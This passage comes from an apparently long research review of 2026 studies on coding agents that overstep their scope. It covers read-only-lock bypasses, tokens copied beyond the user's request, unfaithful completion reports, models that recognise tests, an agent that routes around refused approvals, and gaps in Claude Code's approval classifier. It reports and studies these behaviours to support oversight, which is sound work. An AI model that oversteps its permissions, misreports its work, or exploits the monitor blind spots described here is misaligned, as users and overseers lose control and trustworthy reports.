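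*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tested whether a written rule makes a difference. Lim and Neo cut off 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a second model write the user's messages and the tool results from that point. In one scenario, an edit fails because the file is read-only. The three models tested got around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 runs.

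Without a stated rule, an assistant could reasonably take the lock for a broken setting. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the test with a project instruction not to edit read-only files or change their permissions. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra no longer bypassed the lock in any run, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100. In one of these runs, it acknowledged the rule and then looked for a way around it.

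Stating the limit can also make a test too easy. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which reports about 7,500 runs on harmless tasks, warns that an assistant given a list of permitted actions only has to match its behaviour to the text. Without the list, it has to infer the limits from the task. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that removing the statement of scope in that study raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. An auditor should run both versions to measure how well the assistant follows stated limits and how well it infers unstated ones.

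*ScopeBench* (2026) applies this design to assistants that do security testing. None of its 30 tasks can be completed within the stated scope. An assistant that knows the scope can succeed only by going outside it, so a high success rate is a bad result.

Makers find similar cases by monitoring how their own staff use the assistants. Lim and Neo cite the system card (a maker's published account of a model's tests and risks) for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The card describes the model copying access tokens to another machine to restart a job, when the user had asked it only to keep the job running. Outsiders can't repeat that monitoring because the sessions are private.

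### Checking the final report against the record

An assistant's final report summarises its actions, and researchers can check each claim in it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the preceding conversation and tool records. One researcher labelled the claims and another verified the labels. The study found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%).

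"Unfaithful" claims include false claims and claims that the records don't establish, even if those later turn out to be true. They can be technical explanations or accounts of the work. The sessions came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, so the rate may not apply to private company projects.

Three other tests used narrower definitions. *AgentSWE* (2026) had assistants build or improve other AI agents, and counted a report as unsupported only if the records contradicted it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared the final messages of four coding assistants with the results of tests the assistants couldn't see. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness on small projects in which a shortcut looks like a finished job.

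| Study | Evidence compared with the report | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Earlier conversation and tool records | One researcher, verified by another | 162 of 435 reports had an unfaithful claim |
| *AgentSWE* | Recorded actions, delivered files, test feedback | The research team's comparison | Nine unsupported reports, all claiming completion |
| *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* | Hidden tests | Provisional flags, then a review | 13 of 15 flagged over-claims confirmed |
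| *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* | Changes on disk | Counts and fixed lists of phrases | Most combinations never took the shortcut and called the job done in 12 runs |

Yang and colleagues sorted a separate set of 339 claims that assistants admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Most (69%) exaggerated what real work had achieved, while 13% misreported an action, a quantity or the result of a check. In one case, the assistant cut a code checker's output down to a line showing that 236 files had been checked, then reported "All clean". A later check found an error. In another, 225 tests passed and the assistant reported "Done", but it had sent the changes to the wrong place.

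An assistant's claim that it ran the tests seems more reliable than the conclusion that the code works. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Claude Code and Codex CLI had run the tests before their final message in all 288 steps where the study's program could read the tool calls. But the tests may have covered an earlier version of the code. In *AgentSWE*, four of the six unsupported reports about newly built agents said that code worked or had passed a check, although the final version of the code, or of the relevant part, had never been run.

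Claims about what else changed are harder to check because they may leave something out. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* looks for runs that execute a destructive command and never mention it. A violation can also be mentioned in words that make it sound harmless. In one of Lim and Neo's runs, GPT-5.6 Terra inferred that someone had locked a file deliberately, much as the reasoning in Wiz's audit identified a danger that the prompt hid. It then described removing the lock as a routine repair and didn't mention it again in the next sixty messages.

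Graders can disagree about reports that contain both a claim and a correction. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Codex began one message by saying it had implemented both functions, but further down it reported that its own tests had failed because a package was missing. The author counted the message as an over-claim because of its opening. Another grader might have accepted the correction.

### When a self-report is usable evidence

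An assistant's admission of failure is better evidence than its claim of success. In *AgentSWE*, the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. With so few reports, the true share of false admissions could be as high as 13% (95% confidence). The pattern is still plausible, because training an assistant to complete tasks does little to encourage it to understate its success.

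Reports also seem to describe obstacles better than progress. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 99.7% of the assistants' requests for help fully specified what was blocking the work, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of what the assistant had already done or checked. A developer could use such a request to decide which permission to restore, but would need the records to see what work remained.

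For claims of success, a report is useful mainly as a guide to what to check. The evidence required depends on the claim.

| Claim | Evidence that can settle it |
|---|---|
| "The tests passed" | Full test output, linked to the final version of the files |
| "Nothing else was changed" | An independent log of file changes, including those outside the project |
| "I didn't use any other credentials" | A trace that records which files the assistant's processes read, and any logins |
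| "The fix is live" | The version now running on the server |

Only the trace can show whether the assistant stayed within its permissions and waited for the user's approval before acting. But even a trace may not prove that the work succeeded, so the auditor also has to inspect the result. *AgentSWE* notes that an entry marked as completed in a log of effects doesn't show that the workspace reached the intended state.

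### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding assistants, explains that this can distort results in either direction. A model may take more risks if the test appears to measure task completion, or refuse harmless work if the test appears to measure safety.

Lim and Neo built their tests by continuing real sessions, so that they would be harder to recognise as tests. They asked a model to judge which of two transcripts was more realistic, one of which was always a real session. It chose the continued sessions 42% of the time, the original sessions 43% of the time, and test sessions that a model had written from scratch only 29% of the time. The comparison with the originals used only ten source sessions, so it can't rule out differences in other kinds of work.

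They also searched all 900 test sessions for signs that the model suspected a test. In five, the model expressed some doubt that the session was real, but in none did it firmly say it was being tested. The rate was no higher than in real sessions, where one in 100 had such a sign. Two of the five were Kimi K3 runs in the locked-file scenario, and in one of these the model wondered whether the lock was a "test/sandbox mechanism". The search can find only suspicions the model puts into words, so the true rate could be higher.

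The text in Lim and Neo's test was realistic, but other parts of the test were less so. They used a short imitation of Claude Code's instructions instead of the product itself, and a model made up the tool results. A Claude model also wrote the earlier part of each session, but none of the tested models was a Claude model. A tested model might detect that it hadn't written the earlier messages, and Lim and Neo didn't measure this.

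An auditor could test whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by running the same task in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one without. If the violation rate differs, the signs affect the model's behaviour. If it doesn't, the signs may have no effect, or the model may recognise both versions as tests.

### Models as graders

Reading thousands of traces by hand is slow, so many researchers use a model as the grader, and its errors affect their results. Yang and colleagues built a grader, FaithDetector, that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the records. They tested it on 2,356 claims that people had labelled. Its published scores imply that it caught 421 of 484 unfaithful claims, a miss rate of 13%, and wrongly flagged 42 of 1,872 faithful ones, a false-alarm rate of 2.2%. Given only a simple request to find unfaithful claims, the same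 model missed 40% of them. Yang and colleagues warn that the labels may contain some of the same errors the detector makes, which would make these figures too favourable.

A grader can also apply a rule that readers of the results would not expect. Lim and Neo had a person judge 30 cases without seeing their grading model's verdicts. The person and the model agreed on every locked-file case that the person could decide, but there were only eight. In a scenario where the user only asks questions, they agreed on seven of ten cases. In the other three, the assistant had edited only comments or documents. The written rule counted any edit as a violation, so the model had applied it correctly. But a reader who thinks only changes to the program matter would find the published rate too high.

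Graders may favour related models. Lim and Neo used DeepSeek V4 Flash for every verdict, and one of the three models they tested was DeepSeek V4 Pro. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Terra to rate requests for help written by eight models, including Terra itself. The grading was blind to which model had written each request, but Terra rated its own requests highest, judging that 92.1% contained enough information to act on. Terra may write the best requests, and a second grader from another company would help show whether it does.

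The assistant's report can also mislead the grader. Yang and colleagues cite research in which model graders relied on confident closing language. An auditor can reduce this risk by removing the final report from the trace before grading violations, then grading the report separately. Chen and colleagues used fixed rules to detect unsafe requests and used a model only to rate the requests for help. Because that model saw only the task and the request for help, it could judge whether the request was complete, but not whether it was true.

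## Experiments and usage data on human approval

An approval prompt protects a user who reads it, recognises the danger and refuses. In Wiz's audit, the prompts in three products named the wrong file, so careful reading would not have helped. An accurate prompt can also fail if the user approves it out of habit or does not understand the command. Experiments, usage records and surveys from 2026 give conflicting estimates of how often that happens.

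### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command each

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on 7 August, reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. A research vendor recruited them for a coding study, and they worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

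The testers refused the command in 143 sessions (13.6%), while the approval classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other cells in this table are calculated from these counts.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
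|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The miss rates are therefore 86.4% for the testers and 11.0% for the classifier. The classifier alone caught 800 commands and the testers alone caught 6, a difference that chance can't explain. Blocking every command that either one objected to would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, barely more than the 89.0% that the classifier stopped by itself. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands it missed were probably harder for people too.

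Anthropic doesn't give the number of different commands. If the testers shared a small pool of commands, the classifier's 89% would be much less certain than if it came from 1,053 independent trials, as with repeated runs in an attack suite. The human figure would be less affected, because each decision came from a different person.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like what Anthropic calls approval fatigue, in which people face so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when the command appeared. Unless the choice was random, the late group may have contained more people who click quickly, since they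 get through more prompts.

Fatigue within the session also can't explain most of the misses, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. They may have brought a habit of approving commands from other work, failed to recognise the danger, or not cared what happened to a test machine.

### Which way the design could bias the result

The test environment probably made the testers look less careful than developers are with their own code. They had nothing of their own to lose, and they may have assumed, correctly, that a paid study wouldn't let them do any damage. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 82.2% of the 107 software practitioners surveyed said they were more likely to grant a permission request in a controlled or isolated environment. Developers also know which of their own databases and branches matter, while a tester in an unfamiliar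 project has to guess. However, deadlines can make developers less careful too. One interviewee in the same paper admitted to approving requests without much thought when rushing to deliver.

Knowing about the evaluation could have made testers more careful, or it could have made them focus on finishing the coding task, which they had reason to think was being assessed. Anthropic calls them professional testers but doesn't report how many regularly use a terminal. If few did, the 13.6% understates what experienced developers would catch.

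Anthropic chose the commands, and this may have favoured its classifier. The classifier works from a list of more than twenty kinds of action to block, and a command that Anthropic considers clearly dangerous is probably on that list. Inserting the command from outside also made it easier for the classifier to catch. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. That error is less likely when the command is unrelated to the user's task. The 89% is therefore probably higher than the classifier's rate for dangerous actions that arise from the user's own request. An out-of-place command was probably easier for the testers to spot too, so their rate for subtler commands could be even lower than 13.6%.

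A more basic problem is that Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, or how many the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. Without these false-alarm rates, the test favours whichever reviewer refuses more readily, and one who refused every command would score 100%. Anthropic's published false-alarm rate of 0.4% doesn't supply the missing figures, because it comes from its own employees' work. If the testers refused 3% of harmless prompts, their 13.6% score shows that some of them noticed the danger, but if they refused 13%, their refusals had almost nothing to do with danger.

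None of this is likely to reverse the ranking for blatant commands, because the testers would have had to catch more than six times as many to match the classifier. But 13.6% is a poor estimate for developers working on code they know, and a worse one for people who read every prompt. Anthropic wrote in March that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves each action.

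### What users approve, and what they are never asked

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. It doesn't specify whether the two figures cover the same kinds of user and prompt, so the increase isn't evidence that attention declined. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, and Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely than individual commands. That may be true, but users can also reject a safe plan because they want a different design, and they rarely have a comparable reason to refuse a command that runs the tests.

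The approval rate excludes actions for which users have turned off prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which can run nearly anything. It is unclear from the wording whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. Almost everyone with a rule has a very broad one under the first reading, while about half do under the second, or roughly 24% of all active users.

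The security company UpGuard (2026) provides a partial outside check. In January it analysed 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub. Of these, 14.5% allowed any Python program, 14.4% allowed any JavaScript program through Node.js, and 2.6% allowed direct use of a shell, so at most 31.5% contained any of these rules. That fits better with half of rule-makers having a broad rule than with almost all of them having one, though one user can have many files and habits may have changed by June.

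UpGuard also found that 22.2% of the settings files let the assistant delete files without asking, and only 1.1% contained any deny rule. Developers normally keep these settings out of public repositories, so the people who published them may be less careful than most. UpGuard sometimes writes as though each settings file came from a different user, which it can't establish from its data.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at least once turned prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because it includes users who set only one narrow rule for a test command. More seriously, 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off. If dangerous commands were equally common in all sessions, and people caught 13.6% of them when prompts were on, they would catch only about 10% overall. These figures describe Claude Code before auto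 mode became the default, so the share of sessions with no review may have fallen since.

### Why a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness

In an invented set of 1,000 prompts, 10 are dangerous and 990 are harmless. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. Three less perfect reviewers could each approve exactly 97%:

| Reviewer | Dangerous prompts refused (of 10) | Harmless prompts refused (of 990) | Approval rate | Miss rate |
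|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every danger, somewhat overcautious | 10 | 20 | 97% | 0% |
| Catches about as many as Anthropic's testers | 1 | 29 | 97% | 90% |
| Refuses only for reasons of taste | 0 | 30 | 97% | 100% |

The approval rate can't distinguish between them because it depends almost entirely on the harmless prompts. It becomes informative only when an independent source establishes how many prompts are dangerous. If 50 in 1,000 were dangerous and the user refused only 30, at least 20 dangerous commands must have gone through. In general:

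miss rate ≥ 1 − (prompts refused / dangerous prompts)

With 50 dangerous prompts, the miss rate would be at least 40%. With 10, the formula gives a negative number, so it sets no useful minimum.

Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high approval rate suggests users are clicking by reflex. The tester experiment is much stronger evidence of this than the approval rate, because the experimenters knew which prompt was dangerous.

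### An experiment in which people refused more often

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) measured both kinds of error and found that reviewers were far more careful. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and booking travel. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, for example by reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

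In one group, 34 people approved or refused every action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions. Approval of overreach varied greatly between actions. Thirty people approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many would consider helpful, but only 12 approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet. Excluding the airport call, the group blocked 68% of the overreach.

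Users who stop most bad actions could have much the same approval rate as users who stop hardly any. If only 1% of prompts involved overreach, people with these error rates would approve about 94% of all prompts, close to the 93% that Anthropic first reported for Claude Code.

Several differences could explain why Yan's participants refused so much more often than Anthropic's testers. Nearly two in five of their prompts involved overreach, which gave them reason to stay alert, while the testers saw one dangerous command among possibly dozens of ordinary prompts. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount of money, whereas a shell command requires the reader to work out its consequences. Yan's participants also had a list of tasks to check each action against, and no code to write in the meantime. The studies also measured different things,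 since overreach can be harmless and a dangerous command may be what the user asked for.

Seeing fewer prompts did not appear to make participants in Yan's experiment more careful. In a second group, a model approved eight necessary actions by itself, leaving participants with 10 prompts instead of 18. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the group that saw every prompt. But 18 prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue, and Anthropic's testers reached their lowest refusal rate only after 50 prompts.

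A third group wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and "allow" for only 10. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions that these rules sent back to them. Overall, the group blocked only 40% of the overreach. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so comparisons with this group are less reliable than the comparison between the other two.

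Yan's participants set few "allow" rules, whereas about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written one. The participants set their rules before any prompt had interrupted them, while Claude Code users can add one whenever the prompts become annoying. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure, so a product shouldn't treat it as proof that the user wants the same decision made automatically.

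### What developers report about their own approvals

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third (33.6%) had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee stopped paying attention after seeing many similar requests. Another became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about AI agents. Older studies of Android permissions and browser warnings also found that people paid limited attention to prompts, and even less when the prompts were repeated.

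For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September about how often they approved seven types of action without close review. The share answering "often" or "very often" ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for access to the internet and connected tools, and 64% gave one of those answers for at least one type.

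In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who closely reviewed most or all of the assistant's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents involving coding assistants approved without close review more often than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long respondents had used assistants, since heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more. The survey can't show whether the awareness or the approval habit came first.

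In both surveys, a substantial minority said they approve many requests with little attention. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, but 86% of testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a command that was meant to be obviously dangerous. People may overstate their care in surveys, or they may look closely at a command and still not understand it. The experiment's artificial setting could also explain some of the gap. Both surveys relied on volunteers, and neither compared the answers with what respondents approved in practice.

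People who approve actions quickly may still keep control of the assistant. Wu and colleagues note that quick approval can be reasonable for familiar or low-risk actions, and 57% of their respondents watched the assistant's output and stepped in when necessary. In February, Anthropic published a separate study of usage records. The Decoder reported that new users in that study let the assistant run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users gave it more freedom. According to Wu and colleagues, the study also found that experienced users interrupted the assistant more often. A user who watches the output can notice when the assistant has misunderstood the task, but a deletion may finish before the user can react.

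A refusal doesn't necessarily prevent the refused action either. One developer told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The developer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. An experiment that records only the click would count these refusals as successes, even if the assistant later reached the same result without triggering a prompt.

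### Separating fatigue from poor information

Products should show fewer prompts if fatigue causes most misses. But that won't help much if people can't tell what a command will do, in which case products need to explain the effects better. The existing studies can't separate these causes. Anthropic's testers did worse as they saw more prompts, but most had missed the danger even early on. Yan's participants saw clear descriptions and did much better, but their task and share of bad actions were also different.

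One result in the survey by Wu and colleagues supports giving developers better information. Developers who inspected the line-by-line changes to their code were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. The researchers suggest that a visible list of changes gives people something concrete to check, but cautious developers may also be more likely both to inspect changes and to review actions closely. Wu and colleagues leave it to future experiments to test whether previewing an action's effects improves decisions or only makes people more confident. In a test of Caper, the system that runs a command in a container before asking for approval, such previews improved decisions, but the approver was a model rather than a person.

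An experiment could vary both factors at once by randomly assigning developers to see one dangerous command after either 5 or 60 ordinary prompts, and either alone or with a list of the files it would change. The developers would work on disposable copies of their own projects, so they could recognise what was at stake without risking it. Researchers would also need to mix in some harmless but unusual commands to measure the false-alarm rate. Recording how long each prompt stayed on the screen would help distinguish people who never read the command from those who read it and misjudged it. With 200 developers in each of the four groups, a difference as large as the fall from 17% to 5% would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

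## Evaluations by the tool's own maker

Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that the approval classifier in Claude Code's auto mode works, but it also holds most of the data needed to find out. Auto mode is a useful case for judging makers' own evaluations because an outside team tested it within weeks of Anthropic publishing its design and error rates in March 2026. Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions, while the outside team reported that auto mode let through 81%.

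### Which actions reach the classifier

In auto mode, Claude Code lets the model read files, search code and update its to-do list without review, because these actions can't change the system. It also applies the user's saved allow rules before the classifier runs, but suspends rules that would permit almost anything, such as any shell command or any Python program. Otherwise the classifier would never see the commands that can do the most damage. Anthropic accepts that its list of rules to suspend is incomplete.

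File edits inside the project folder also run without review. Anthropic exempts them because reviewing every routine edit would slow the work and developers can inspect edits in version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to connected tools, file operations outside the project and tasks the model delegates to another model.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the tool calls, but not the model's explanations or the results of earlier calls. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward allowing a bad action, and the results because they are the main route for prompt injection. But the remaining input may not show where a detail came from. For example, if the model tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the input doesn't show whether the model found that job in a list or invented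 it. The classifier also can't look up who owns the job.

The review has two stages. The first is fast, answers only yes or no, and has instructions to lean towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage considers the same material at more length and makes the final decision. When an action is blocked, the harness sends the model the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to take over. If no user is present, the session ends.

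### The March 2026 evaluation

Anthropic used three sets of cases. The confidence intervals in the table are calculated from its published rates and treat each case as independent.

| Cases | Number | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages | 95% interval, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | False-alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% | 9% to 30% |
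| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4.4% to 7.3% |

The 17% figure comes from 9 misses in 52 cases, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be half that or nearly double. Anthropic calls 17% "the honest number" and says the set is small because each case requires the model to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label the attempt.

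The first-stage figure for the same 52 cases, 6.6%, doesn't match a whole number of misses, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Leaving out some of the cases couldn't produce it either, because 6.6% requires at least 61 cases. Anthropic doesn't explain the figure in its account, but it may have averaged several runs or given some cases more weight than others. Averaging would make the rate for these actions more precise, but the set would still contain only 52 of them.

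The first stage missed about 7% of the overeager actions, and the second stage released another 10% that the first had flagged. The second stage also removed about 810 of the 850 false alarms in the 10,000 ordinary calls. Anthropic accepted more than twice as many misses to make the product usable. A customer with valuable systems and more tolerance for false alarms might prefer the first stage alone.

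The false-alarm rate has a narrower interval, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that the 10,000 calls were harmless or say whether they include calls that skip the classifier. If half of them skipped it, the false-alarm rate for the calls it reviewed would be 0.8%.

Anthropic reported in August that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, had included a block since mid-May, and called this evidence that the classifier was "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 reviewed actions, all harmless, would have a 10% chance of at least one block, so Gusto's figure could arise even if the classifier stopped nothing dangerous.

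### Cases that somebody noticed

The 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. A classifier may also miss actions that seemed routine to employees, so the excluded cases are probably harder to detect on average.

Suppose the model attempts 200 dangerous actions and employees notice 50 of them. The classifier misses 8 of those 50, or 16%. If it also misses 60 of the 150 that nobody noticed, its overall miss rate is 68 in 200, or 34%. The evaluation would report only the 16%. However, some actions may go unnoticed because they do little harm, and missing those matters less.

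Anthropic also used its 52 overeager cases to make design decisions. It tuned the first stage on them and chose what text to remove partly because a version with more text did worse on them. A design chosen for its score on these cases will tend to do somewhat worse on new ones. The remedy is to set aside some cases until the design is final, which is difficult with so few.

Collecting more cases of the same kind may have become harder. Anthropic staff told the programmer Simon Willison that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. Employees who no longer see most prompts can't refuse those actions, so new cases must come mainly from the classifier's blocks and from later investigations. A test set built from the classifier's blocks would be circular, because it would leave out every action the classifier missed.

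### Dangerous actions that skip the check

A miss rate also depends on which dangerous actions are in the denominator. In an invented set of 100 dangerous actions, 40 skip the classifier and run. The classifier reviews the other 60 and misses 10. Its miss rate is 10 in 60, or 17%, but the product has let through 50 of 100. With u as the share of dangerous actions that skip review and m as the classifier's miss rate, the miss rate for the whole product is:

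u + (1 − u) × m

Here that is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.167, or 50%. An engineer improving the classifier needs the first rate, and a user who wants to know how much protection the product gives needs the second. Improving the classifier can't bring the second rate below u.

Anthropic says it evaluated the full pipeline, but it defines the miss rate as the share of dangerous actions that the classifier lets through. It doesn't report how many of the 52 actions, if any, were edits inside the project folder. All the examples it gives from its incident log would have reached the classifier. The 17% is therefore best read as a rate for actions the classifier reviewed, and Anthropic hasn't published u.

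### An independent stress test

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with requests that were clear in purpose but vague about their limits. The 128 prompts covered four jobs: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a shared cluster, restarting faulty services and deleting old files from cloud storage. One prompt asked the assistant to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" when other people had similar jobs.

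The researchers varied how directly the user stated the request, how many items it could match, and whether it concerned a low-risk or a production system. Each prompt had a fixed list of items that the assistant was allowed to change, based on the owner, ticket number and system. Each prompt ran once in an isolated container with simulated services, and the assistant used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The assistant attempted 253 actions that would change something. Another model, Claude Opus, compared each action with the list, and the researchers recorded whether auto mode had allowed it. The counts below are the researchers' own or are calculated from those.

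| Job | Unsafe actions | Skipped the classifier | Reviewed and allowed | Blocked | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete branches | 22 | 0 | 17 | 5 | 2 of 10 |
| Cancel jobs | 32 | 2 | 15 | 15 | 6 of 57 |
| Restart services | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 13 of 40 |
| Delete stored files | 84 | 49 | 29 | 6 | 1 of 4 |
| All | 142 | 51 | 64 | 27 | 22 of 111 |

Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unsafe actions (81%), with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 87% that allows for similarity between actions from the same prompt. The classifier reviewed 91 of the unsafe actions and missed 64 (70%). It had trouble telling permitted targets from forbidden ones and was not simply too lenient, since it also blocked 22 of the 69 harmless actions it reviewed (32%).

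Auto mode had a small net benefit. The assistant completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely with permission checks off, and 42 with auto mode on. Each prompt was run only once, so a difference of four tasks could easily be chance. Most of the improvement came in tasks that involved restarting services, where the classifier stopped some unauthorised restarts of production systems.

Ji and colleagues report a higher miss rate when the request named a single item (94%) than when it covered a wide range (78%). They suggest that the classifier reacts to the size of an operation without checking that the user authorised each target. This is plausible because the classifier doesn't receive the lists that would show who owns what. But the evidence for the trend is weak. They state that the two confidence intervals don't overlap, but the published intervals do (83% to 100% and 66% to 89%), and the mix of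 jobs also differed between the groups.

The paper also gives the wrong false-alarm rate for restarting services. It divides the 13 blocked harmless actions by all 44 actions to get 29.5%, but dividing by the 40 harmless ones gives 32.5%. The harness returned blocked commands to the model, which tried them again one at a time, so a few disagreements about the same request could add several false alarms.

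A person checked 50 of the model's judgements and agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues report that changing the six disputed labels would lower the overall miss rate only to 79.6%. That test is too mild, because the same rate of disagreement across all 253 labels would put about 30 in dispute. Even if the model had wrongly counted 30 harmless actions as misses, the miss rate would still be 76%. Grading errors therefore can't account for most of the result.

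### Why 17% and 81% differ

Counting only reviewed actions lowers the stress test's miss rate from 81% to 70%. If Anthropic's 52 cases were all reviewed actions, the difference in denominators explains about 11 of the 64 percentage points between the two studies. Anthropic's small sample doesn't explain the rest, since the upper end of its interval is 30%, well below 70%.

Differences between versions of the classifier probably explain little of the gap, because both evaluations took place in the spring of 2026. Anthropic could still have changed the classifier between the two evaluations, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that it may change between versions.

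Most of the remaining difference probably comes from how the cases were chosen. The stress test deliberately places permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic's set contains whatever its employees happened to notice. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from treating a general request as consent to a specific action. The stress test consists almost entirely of general requests, so it should produce many more of these errors.

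Ji and colleagues present the gap as a difference in workload, not a flaw in Anthropic's measurement. They describe the 17% as a rate on production traffic, which is slightly too generous, because the 52 dangerous actions are a curated set and only the false-alarm rate comes from ordinary traffic.

The stress test's unusual scenarios are still relevant to real use. Two of them closely resemble requests from Anthropic's own incident log, to "clean up old branches" and to "cancel my job". Anthropic uses these requests to illustrate auto mode and writes that the classifier would block the assistant's overreach in each. In the stress test, auto mode allowed 17 of 22 unsafe actions on branches and 17 of 32 on jobs. The test scenarios differ in detail from the logged incidents, but anyone who read only Anthropic's examples would have expected better results.

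The test's design also makes the 81% too high as an estimate for ordinary work. The simulated services stored their records in files inside the project folder. When the model couldn't find the expected command-line tool, it often edited these files directly, and the classifier did not review the edits. All 51 unreviewed misses came from such edits or from overwriting the files with a similar tool. Editing a local file would not normally delete an object from a real cloud service. The lack of review matters more in projects where text files control live infrastructure, because an edit can take effect there when other software applies it.

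The scoring rule is also debatable for the broadest requests. Some prompts asked the assistant to deal with "the stale jobs" in a range of tickets, without the word "my", but the list still permitted only the user's own jobs. The list makes the scoring consistent, but a reasonable person might think that the user had authorised more.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study from an overlapping team, measured how often assistants overstep on such requests when there is no approval check. The team ran 2,208 prompts covering 69 jobs on five combinations of product and model. Of the runs in which the assistant acted, 68% were fully safe when the request identified one target, but only 9% were when it could match several. Assistants were about as likely to act on a request in a shared or production system as on the same request in a contained one. An approval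 check is therefore most needed when the target is vague, though the study can't show how often developers write such requests.

That study also shows how much the rate of overstepping depends on which runs are counted. The abstract gives a range of 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but this includes only runs in which the assistant acted. Across all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. Claude Code with the model Haiku 4.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 both overstepped in about 56% of the runs in which they acted. Across all runs, DeepSeek overstepped in 46% and Haiku in 27%, because DeepSeek acted in 83% of runs and Haiku in only 48%.

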